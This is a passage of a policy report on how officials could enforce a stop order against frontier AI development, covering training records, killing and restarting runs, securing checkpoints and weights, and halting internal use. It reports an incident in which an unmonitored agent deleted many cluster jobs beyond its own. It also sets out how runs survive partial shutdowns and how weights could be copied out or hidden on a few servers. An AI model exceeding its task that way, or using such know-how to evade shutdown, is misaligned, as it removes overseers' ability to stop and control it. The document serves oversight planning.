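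The evaluators saw the kind of records a stop order would depend on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, test scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model. The evaluators also learned when models became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, observes that such a date places a model the company never releases on the same timeline as the public ones. An official with these records would have a good idea of what Anthropic had trained and what it planned next.

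But Anthropic decided what METR could have access to, and could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. That check was probably the item on METR's agenda closest to an inventory of what the clusters were being used for.

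Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. That concern is plausible, since details of a training method are very useful to competitors. It would not apply in the same way to a cluster's address or a run's start date, although companies keep those secret too. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

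The redactions could matter to someone deciding whether to order a stop. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. The two statements are compatible, but the private one is more worrying. METR's evaluators read the private version and judged in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

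A committee of the UK House of Commons has since tried to get the full text. On December 4, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a case against publication does not justify refusing to show the material to Parliament in private.

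A government with the legal power to demand records could overcome such a refusal. Its most useful demand would be for the scheduler's list of current jobs, with the chips, site and model for each, because officials could answer all three questions from it. The developer would still compile the list, and officials could check that it was complete only by examining the machines, as inspectors might after a stop order.

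## How a training run is paused or ended

An engineer can end a training run with one command after finding the run in the scheduler's list of jobs. Developers routinely halt their largest runs to repair machines or change the code. Hardware also fails so often that developers have built software to restart runs automatically. For a stop to last, an engineer must first prevent that software from restarting the run.

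### How thousands of chips train one model

A frontier model is too big for the memory of one chip, so engineers divide it among many. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3 405B. Meta cut the model into 16 consecutive stages and split the arithmetic of each stage among eight chips, usually the eight in one server, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. Meta ran 128 copies side by side, each on its own share of the data, for a total of 16,384 chips.

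In each training step, the copies of the model split a batch (about 16 million tokens, or word fragments, for most of the Llama 3 run) and then combine their corrections to the weights. No copy can begin the next step until this is done, so one broken chip can delay all the others. At the speed Meta reports, a step took roughly six seconds.

Between checkpoints, the latest state of the run exists only in working memory and is lost if the power fails. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains a record of which data comes next and the optimizer state, which is mostly running averages of past corrections that help set the size of the next ones. The optimizer state is the largest part; *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) puts its memory use at six times that of the weights for a widely used training method. By that ratio, a model with two terabytes of weights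 would need about 14 terabytes for a full checkpoint. Meta's storage for Llama 3 could write two terabytes a second, so it could save such a checkpoint in about seven seconds.

Large developers add control software on top of the scheduler. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a small program on every machine reports to a central controller, which can halt the job, replace a faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint.

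### An orderly stop

A stop order would reach executives and lawyers first, and they would have to instruct an engineer who controls the job. Relaying the order could easily take longer than the technical work. On June 12, Anthropic took almost five hours to withdraw two models, a task it was well prepared for.

The engineer should begin by switching off automatic restart, because the control software may otherwise treat killed processes as a crash and bring the run back within minutes. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, describes three levels of automatic restart, in which the software can restart a crashed process, replace the part of the job that ran on a failed machine, or reschedule the whole job. Training then resumes from the latest checkpoint. The engineer also has to cancel any queued copies of the job and release the standby machines. ByteDance's standbys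 have the training software already loaded and repeatedly check with the controller whether to join. Less automated clusters don't have this problem. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European language models, says the team had to resubmit the job by hand after every failure.

The run then finishes its current step and saves its state. On 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues found that a standard method of saving held up training for 13 seconds. ByteDance's method held it up for 0.02 seconds, because it does most of the copying in the background. With a background save, the engineer has to wait until the copy reaches permanent storage before ending the processes. Finally, the scheduler returns the chips to the common pool, and somebody has to make sure it doesn't assign them to another job working on the same model.

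When ByteDance's engineers want to change the code during a training run, they halt the job and resume it on the same machines. On 16,384 chips, this took 65 seconds from the request to when training resumed. Dismantling the job completely and reallocating every machine took almost 13 minutes. Both figures include the restart, which a stop order wouldn't require, so the technical part of an orderly stop should take a few minutes at most on a similar cluster.

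Engineers also get plenty of practice at stopping and restarting runs. ByteDance recorded 9,582 deliberate restarts across all its training jobs in three months. Its staff made 31 deliberate restarts during one month-long run on 9,600 chips, about one a day.

### Losing power or the network without warning

A power cut leaves no time to save, so the run can resume only from the last checkpoint that survived. Which checkpoints survive depends on where the developer stores them. Failures usually hit one machine at a time, so newer systems save very often to the memory of neighboring machines and less often to slower, safer storage. *TierCheck* (2026), for example, keeps checkpoints in three tiers and uses the third when a whole rack fails. Cutting power to a building would erase every copy held in memory there, but copies on drives or in another building would remain.

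Wan and colleagues report that if the cluster's internal network fails, a job can hang for 30 or 60 minutes before the communication software times out, although good monitoring detects the problem much sooner. Cutting only the building's outside connections would probably make a run fail soon if its data or storage is elsewhere. In three months, ByteDance counted 1,104 incidents caused by errors in a single storage system.

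### How often runs fail and recover

Meta published unusually full records for Llama 3. During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 chips, it counted 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. The run was therefore unexpectedly interrupted about every 3.1 hours. (Later papers often give 2.78 hours, which includes the planned interruptions.) The run still did useful work more than 90% of the time, and engineers had to make a significant manual intervention only three times.

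Recovery has improved since. ByteDance kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive up to 97% of the time. Keeping a run productive gets harder as clusters grow, because failures become more frequent and each restart takes longer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on Meta's largest clusters would fail every 18 minutes. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, and at that length only eight minutes in every 18, or 44%, would be left for training. Much of the delay came from finding replacement chips and reopening the connections among all the others. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that the chips cannot load the checkpoint until those connections are back.

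To avoid restarting the whole run when a chip fails, the Meta engineers divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand chips, each with a complete copy of the model. Only the group with the failed chip drops out, while the others continue training. Once repaired, the group rejoins by copying the current state from a working one. In a test on about 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to three minutes and raised productive time to 80%. The engineers were able to run only one test at that scale, but the method shows that developers will go to great lengths to keep a run going when part of the cluster goes offline.

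### What an abrupt cut costs the developer

Developers choose how often to save by balancing two kinds of waste. Let S be the time one save takes, T the interval between saves and F the average time between failures. Saving uses up a fraction S/T of the running time. Each failure destroys, on average, the work of half an interval, so failures waste a further T/(2F). The total is smallest when

T = √(2 × S × F).

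J. W. Young published this approximation in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* and note that the approximation holds when the system detects failures quickly compared with the interval. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average loss is half an interval whatever the statistical pattern of the failures. The same average should apply when officials cut the power, provided they don't time the cut to fall just before a save.

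Llama 3's training run failed once every 186 minutes on average. If a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. An abrupt cut would then destroy about 10 minutes of work on average. The table repeats the calculation for ByteDance's 13-second save and for Meta's estimate of a failure every 18 minutes.

| Average time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Average loss from an abrupt cut |
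|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3.1 hours | 13 seconds | 9 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 18 minutes | 13 seconds | 2.8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

By this formula, an unreliable cluster loses less work in a sudden power cut because its operators save more often. Practice varies. Meta's 100,000-chip system writes to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, because a failed group of chips normally recovers from neighboring groups. Cutting power to the entire cluster would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average.

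These losses are tiny. At the rental price used earlier, 10 minutes on 16,000 chips costs about $9,000, out of about $100 million for the whole run. The developer would also need time to restart and to replace any machines that the cut broke. But if it has its checkpoints and its chips, it can resume almost where it left off. Meta's software records the position in the training data at every step, so the resumed run neither skips nor repeats a batch.

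A power cut therefore only pauses a run. Whether the run ends for good depends on what happens to the saved checkpoints, and there may be many. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a plan to save 360 checkpoints while training K2, an openly documented model with 65 billion weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping only the last three during reinforcement learning and deleting older ones automatically. Destroying only the optimizer state would not be enough, because the developer could probably continue from the weights, though training would be unsteady until the running averages built up again. Finding and guarding every copy is a separate task from stopping the chips.

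### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides the work among programs that can keep running without one another. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes three roles: rollout machines produce the attempts, the trainer adjusts the weights, and management programs hand out tasks and collect results. In many recent systems the rollout machines and the trainer are separate, so the rollout machines carry on if the trainer fails. Chen and colleagues' system can also turn some rollout machines into a new trainer. They tested it on 256 chips with a model of eight billion weights and deliberately caused frequent failures. It remained productive 80% of the time, compared with 60% for ByteDance's approach of restarting the whole task.

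An engineer who ended only the trainer could therefore leave a large part of the cluster working, and the system might repair itself. Killing rollout machines one at a time would achieve even less. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system that keeps a spare worker ready to take over from a failed one. The management programs are a better target. They run on a few ordinary servers, and most have only one instance. In Chen and colleagues' design, the failure of one restarts the entire task. If the engineer blocks that restart, stopping the management programs should bring down the rest. When the model attempts software tasks, its code runs in isolated test environments, which may sit on other machines and need closing separately.

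Letting the current step finish is also less practical than in pretraining. A step can last from minutes to hours, and *Laminar* (2025) notes that a single attempt at a complex task can take hours. An orderly stop would normally have to save the unfinished attempts or discard them, which wastes computing time but does not damage the weights. Because the steps are so long, it is practical to save after every one, and Chen and colleagues report that saving interrupts training for no more than five seconds. An abrupt cut may therefore lose hours of attempts, which is more than the typical loss in pretraining but still little in a run that can last for weeks.

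### Runs spread over several data centers

A run on 100,000 chips no longer fits in one building. Meta houses its groups of chips in separate, nearby buildings, so cutting the power to one building might only slow the run. Other developers link more distant sites, which *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes as increasingly common.

If a training run spans several sites, the effect of losing one depends on whether the developer has divided the model or only the data. According to *PowerScale* (2026), Microsoft's "AI superfactory" splits the model among sites. Each site then holds a part that the others need, so losing one should halt the run until the developer rearranges it. If the developer divides only the data and each site holds a complete copy of the model, no site is essential.

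DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, makes complete copies practical over slower links. Each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps, which may be dozens or hundreds, before exchanging anything. The sites then compare their weights with the last shared version, average the differences and use the average to update that version. Exchanging every 100 steps takes about a hundredth as much data as exchanging at every step. The extra computing is trivial unless there are many sites with little memory and slow links, according to simulations in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

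In the original method, all sites still wait for one another at each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their method divides the chips into groups called learners, and a central program running on ordinary processors merges whatever updates have arrived. In most of their tests, the program needed an update from only one learner. In a simulation of the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer, a run divided among eight learners was productive 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue on only its healthy chips, and there was essentially no moment when all eight learners were down. New learners could also join mid-run. The real experiments used thousands of chips and models of up to nine billion weights, far below frontier scale.

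With this design, if a government cut the power to seven of eight sites, the last would continue training at about an eighth of the original speed. Shutting down the central program would not stop training either. In the published algorithm, a learner never waits for that program, and it relies on the program's step count to determine when training is complete. Each learner would apparently keep training its own copy of the model without the program until someone ended the job at that site. The copies would diverge and no longer benefit from each other's training, but each would still be a working model. An effective stop therefore has to reach every site. A company that manages all its sites through the same software can stop them quickly. If the sites belong to different cloud providers, each provider may need its own instructions.

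Evidence from outside the large companies is more modest. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a small run on three supercomputers with different hardware. Sites left the run four times, and the system neither lost a block of data nor trained on one twice. But the model was clearly worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.7 against 28.2. This gap may not persist in larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper on these methods, cites research in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew and sometimes beat conventional training.

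Newer variants also depend less on any central point. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange among all participants with an approximate one, so a failed connection does less harm. This was meant for volunteers with poor internet connections, but it would also help a run continue if a stop order removed some participants.

### Many small experiments

A developer's research may consist of thousands of short jobs instead of one long run. ByteDance's records cover 778,135 training jobs over three months, or more than 8,000 a day. The scheduler can cancel thousands of jobs about as easily as one. Deciding which jobs the order covers is harder. A test of new training data on a small model may serve the model named in the order, its successor or neither, and often only the researcher who started the job knows which.

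For a fast and complete stop, the engineer would have to cancel all the team's jobs, then readmit unrelated ones after a review. This interrupts work the order doesn't cover, and the owners of short jobs may not have saved anything. The engineer also has to block new jobs, because many experiments end within hours anyway and researchers or automated agents can submit the next batch as soon as chips become free.

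### The drop in power when a large job stops

Stopping a large synchronized job can disturb the electricity grid by suddenly cutting the job's power draw. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the difference at 667 watts per chip after allowing for power-supply losses, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 chips. The chips can make this change within milliseconds. Power supplies slow it to about 50 milliseconds for the whole facility, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), but that is still almost instant for a power plant. When several campuses run one synchronized job, their power draw rises and falls together, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains, so it would drop at all of them at once.

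The pretraining pauses described earlier cause smaller swings of this kind. The US utility Dominion recorded one repeating about every two and a half seconds and at first mistook it for grid instability. In their paper on power stabilization, Choukse and colleagues warn that swings at the wrong frequency can damage turbines, and explain that utilities may limit how quickly a customer reduces its demand.

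Methods for smoothing power swings affect how a stop looks from outside. Software that keeps idle chips busy can also wind down that extra work gradually. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a similar function built in. When the work ends, the chip holds its power at a preset floor for a set time, then lowers it at a chosen rate. In one test, the floor was 65% of the chip's rated power. Batteries large enough to cover a full shutdown would be expensive for such a rare event, but some designs attempt it. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that spreads a sudden drop in power over tens of seconds.

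If a utility limited power reductions to 10 megawatts a minute, the 100,000-chip job would need almost seven minutes to bring its power down. This need not delay the stop, because the chips can finish their last training step before the reduction begins. But the electricity meter would show the site drawing tens of megawatts for several minutes after training had ended.

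## Securing checkpoints and weights after a stop

When a training run stops, its checkpoints remain in storage. Each one holds a working model, and the developer can resume training from it on other machines. If the government is worried about what the model can do, officials have to secure these files as well as stop the chips.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

A model stopped partway through pretraining is weaker than the finished one would have been. The difference may be small if the run was far along, because later weeks of training usually improve a model less than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning starts from a complete pretrained model, so even the first checkpoint from that stage is useful.

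A developer that lost one cluster to a stop order could resume training from its checkpoints on rented chips elsewhere. In the system that *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes, each saved piece of a checkpoint records its position within the full set of weights, so a cluster that divides the model differently can still load it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also describes checkpoints that don't depend on the arrangement of chips that wrote them.

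A full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model contains two terabytes of weights plus the optimizer state, which *DataStates-LLM* (2024) calls essential for a successful restart. With a common optimizer, the checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages. The total is about 14 terabytes, close to the 13.8 terabytes that *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports for a model of this size. The Olmo-core software needs only 12 bytes per weight.

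Transfer time is the size in bits (eight to a byte) divided by the speed of the link. At 10 gigabits per second, two terabytes take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. These times are for a transfer with exclusive use of the link. The table's last row uses 360 checkpoints, the number the K2 developers planned to save for their much smaller model.

| What moves | Size | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s | 100 gigabits/s |
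|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| 360 full checkpoints | 5,040 TB | 15 months | 47 days | 4.7 days |

Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training the model. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would fill 25 chips. Four ordinary eight-chip servers could run the model for a few users, and satellite images and electricity records would not reveal an installation that small.

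### Freezing the copies first

On June 12, more than four hours passed between the officials' first demand and the letter, long enough to move a full checkpoint at 10 gigabits per second. Nothing suggests that Anthropic moved anything, and the order did not concern the weights. But a developer that intended to evade an order would have had time to prepare.

Officials need to freeze all copies of the checkpoints and weights before the chips stop, or at the same moment. In a freeze, storage administrators block transfers out of the systems that hold the weights, withdraw staff access and suspend automatic backups to other sites. They also preserve the access logs and switch off automatic deletion, since some training software keeps only the last few checkpoints. The engineer stopping the run needs an exception to save the final checkpoint. Different teams often handle storage and scheduling,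 so both need their instructions at the same time.

Training can continue during a freeze, because new checkpoints can still be saved to the same storage. This could ease the problem with the July FRONTIER text, which normally requires officials to give notice before an order. Officials could ask for a freeze when they give notice, although the bill does not list this among their powers.

Some of the necessary controls already exist. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights, and technical blocks on writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. With a limit of 100 megabits per second, copying out two terabytes would take almost two days. The company also requires staff with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Someone with a fast link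 could copy the weights out in less than an hour, so in an emergency the security team should end open sessions immediately.

### Where the copies are

The training cluster's storage holds the checkpoints, usually with backups in another building or with another provider. Every group of servers that runs the model for users or staff also holds the weights, but not the optimizer state. Anthropic's February report shows how widely a commercial model spreads. The company served Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need clearances and Anthropic did not monitor usage. Anthropic built the most capable Claude Gov model on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

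The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expects this to become rarer. Outside evaluators are less of a concern because they can usually test a model without having a copy of its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that outsiders access its most capable models online so that the weights remain controlled.

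An inventory also has to cover variants, such as versions that customers or researchers have trained further. Anthropic's report sorts its models into categories without naming each one, which is reasonable for a public document but too vague for a custody order. Two products can also share one set of weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. If officials had sealed every copy of those weights in June, they could not have restored Mythos 5 alone for selected institutions without unsealing at least one copy.

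### How well developers protect weights

If the developer keeps the weights, protecting them depends on the developer's security. The usual scale for rating that security is the five levels defined in the research institute RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and some insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

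On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The exact rating is uncertain, but Anthropic acknowledges in its own reports that its protection does not extend to nation-state attackers. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company wrote that no frontier developer could yet withstand the most capable state attackers. It also expected defending against them to get harder, partly because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies.

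Insiders matter to a stop order because they would have to carry out the freeze. Anthropic's standard does not cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", a group the February report defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the change log for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The rule requiring a second person's approval helps, because one unwilling employee could not easily act alone.

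Staff at cloud companies are another group of insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage logically includes espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host its models.

Other developers have promised less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's report only "if and when" its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. The international report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though an undetected theft would not appear in that record.

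Better protection is years away. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a draft for reaching security level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and warn that developers cannot add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. Under their design, each isolated enclave for weights occupies a single facility, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection means large transfers can only be made on encrypted drives. This would also make a freeze much simpler, because officials would have few places to check. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the design might rule out training across several sites, which developers increasingly want to do.

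### Four ways to hold the weights

Once the copies are frozen, officials have to decide who keeps them.

| Option | What it requires | What it prevents | Reversible? | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps them under a duty to preserve | An inventory, access logs and penalties | Deletion and open reuse by a developer that obeys | Yes, immediately | Insiders may copy the weights or resume training in secret |
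| Officials control the encryption keys | Encryption of every copy, a trusted key holder, and shutdown of running copies | Use of any sealed copy | Yes, while the keys survive | Losing the key destroys the model; stealing it opens every sealed copy |
| Government takes custody | A secure facility, and removal of the developer's copies | Use by the developer | Yes, by returning them | A new target for theft, and possible use by the government itself |
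| Destruction | A complete inventory and witnesses | Use of the destroyed copies | No, except by retraining | Loss of evidence; any hidden copy survives |

A duty to preserve checkpoints and weights is the quickest measure to impose, because one sentence in the stop order can create it. It relies entirely on the developer to comply, so it suits a short suspension of training at a company that officials broadly trust.

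If a central service already manages the encryption keys, administrators can seal the checkpoints in minutes by disabling those keys. Somebody may have kept an old key, though, so it is more secure to re-encrypt every file under a new one. At 273 gigabytes per second, the speed the Megatron-LM cluster reached when saving checkpoints, rewriting 360 full checkpoints would take about five hours. Officials can split the new key so that the developer and the government must both agree to open the files.

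This kind of seal protects only stored files. A server that is running the model has already decrypted the weights, so administrators have to shut it down and clear its memory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends research on hardware that would itself protect the weights. Current chips offer only partial protection. Thiergart and colleagues explain that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attack.

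To take custody of the checkpoints, the government would have to move them, and transferring all 360 at 10 gigabits per second would take 47 days. Officials would more likely carry them on about 170 drives of 30 terabytes each, or take only the latest few checkpoints and destroy the rest. The receiving facility should be at least as secure as the one the weights came from. Amazon's classified clouds show that accredited systems can host a powerful model for agencies to use, but preventing anyone from using a model is a different job.

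The larger objection to a transfer is what the government might do with the weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief who had the weights could remove their safeguards, and an agency with custody could do the same. A company already arguing with the Pentagon over military use, as Anthropic was in June, would have good reason to resist handing them over.

Destruction is the hardest option to justify in an emergency, because the loss would last long after a provisional order ended. Destroying the weights also leaves the developer with what it learned. RAND observes in a follow-up study that the insights behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people, which makes them far harder to contain than weights. If the developer still has its data and chips, destroying every checkpoint delays it by roughly the length of one training run.

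For a temporary order, splitting the key to the sealed copies between the government and the developer seems the best compromise. Neither could use the copies alone, but together they could restore the model if the order lapsed. A duty to preserve the weights and checkpoints would apply from the first minute, while they are being sealed. Officials would need to rehearse this with developers beforehand. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of weight security as "medium", meaning that real-world use still takes significant effort.

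### Whether anyone can prove that no copy remains

Nobody can conclusively prove that no other copies of the weights exist. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so investigators cannot detect copies by examining it. They can search known systems for files with the same digital fingerprint, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint. They can also take sworn statements, which give staff a reason to be truthful, but witnesses cannot disclose copies they don't know about.

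Officials can narrow the possibilities with storage logs, which show who opened a checkpoint, and network records, which show how much data left the building. If both are complete and no outgoing transfer approached two terabytes, even in pieces, a copy of the full weights probably did not leave over the network, though it could have left on a drive. A checkpoint written 20 minutes before the freeze could not have crossed a 10-gigabit link in full, but one that is six months old could have been copied many times. Officials could be most confident that no copy left if the model was new, unreleased and held at a single site, and much less confident if several cloud companies had served it for a year.

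Records are often incomplete. The August risk report, as ai.rud.is summarizes it, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of the agents it launched deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In another case, for eleven months, a setting that switched off certain safety classifiers for outside contractors also switched off the logging of what those classifiers would have flagged. Neither incident involved copying weights, but a similar gap in storage or network logs would leave officials relying on the developer's word.

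### Checkpoints as evidence

Investigators may want to know when a model acquired a dangerous ability, what training produced it and whether staff noticed. A series of checkpoints lets them test the model at each stage, and the scheduler's records and the transcripts from reinforcement learning help explain the results. Without this evidence, officials and the developer may be unable to show whether the order was justified. For example, Anthropic could not have compared Fable 5 with other models in June if officials had destroyed it.

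Investigators cannot test a model's abilities from its fingerprint or a written description, so keeping evidence means keeping a usable model. Officials could reduce the risk of theft by keeping only a few checkpoints from different stages of training and sealing them separately from the developer's other files. They could also leave out the optimizer state, which testing does not require. Each checkpoint would then take up two terabytes, but a thief could still run it on four servers.

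## Stopping a developer's internal use of a trained model

Developers use new models on their own projects before selling them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Some models never go on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its Mythos models and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An order like the one in June would have barred only the company's foreign staff from using Model 2.

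In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. California's periodic risk summaries have since filled a little of that gap, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) still describes a system in which most duties begin at release and internal use gives outsiders no signals to follow. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. A stop order should name internal use explicitly to avoid a dispute over whether "deploy" covers it.

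### What the models do inside the company

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In August, Anthropic called the share a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its employees use. By June 11, 2026, its coding agent Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens they generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined.

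AI's share of research is harder to measure. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in a combined 800 hours, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

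Models also help to run and guard the company's systems. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and it found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two or three days. Claude also checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws. According to ai.rud.is, two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, scan records of internal AI use, and researchers review about 50 suspicious cases a week. Some of this work needs powerful permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier.

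### Carrying out the stop

Officials would have a big advantage because a single company controls the model, the machines and the staff accounts. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls the model, sending it the result of the last action and receiving the next instruction. If the model stops answering, the agent cannot continue, wherever it is running. Engineers can therefore halt thousands of agents without first finding each one, by blocking their calls at the service that handles requests to the model.

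However, commands the agents have already given will keep running. If an agent launched a two-day training job an hour ago, the job can finish without it. The table sets out what a full stop involves, with rough time estimates for a company that has rehearsed it.

| Step | Who does it | Likely time | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the model's versions and derived models | Research and release teams | Minutes with a current list, otherwise days | Copies under other names |
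| Refuse new requests to the model | Team running the internal model service | Minutes | Servers that staff set up separately |
| Revoke staff logins and program keys | Security team | Minutes to hours | Open sessions and shared keys |
| End agents and cancel their jobs | Cluster engineers | Minutes to hours | Work on outside services |
| Shut the inference servers and clear their memory | Cluster engineers | Under an hour | Software that restarts failed servers |
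| Block redeployment | Storage and security teams | Under an hour | Copies on researchers' own machines |

The list of models to be stopped takes the longest to prepare, so the developer should have it ready before an emergency. Anthropic's February risk report has an appendix listing Claude models by release date. An order against internal use would need a list that also covers unreleased models, intermediate checkpoints and research variants. Some variants are "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with every request and do not offer to the public. If the company has no such list, engineers should first block requests to every version they know about, then block requests to the others as they find them.

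A developer can revoke access quickly once its security team knows what to revoke. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labeling companies obtained a key that gave them access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is, but the contractors had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

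Programs also have keys, and one key may serve several models or belong to a tool that many teams share. Stix and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind proposal to treat an AI system as a user with its own identity and permissions. Administrators could then cut off one model everywhere without locking out the employees who use it. They would also have to stop internal tools from switching automatically to a closely related model.

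The engineers then cancel the agents' jobs, including jobs still waiting for chips. Agents can launch other agents, so blocking new launches first is safer. In the earlier case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic noticed the unmonitored agents only because of the damage. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented it.

A company that had rehearsed could probably close the main routes within an hour or two. A first attempt would probably take longer than the almost five hours Anthropic needed in June to cut off customers, which is an easier task.

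### Copies, successors and outside accounts

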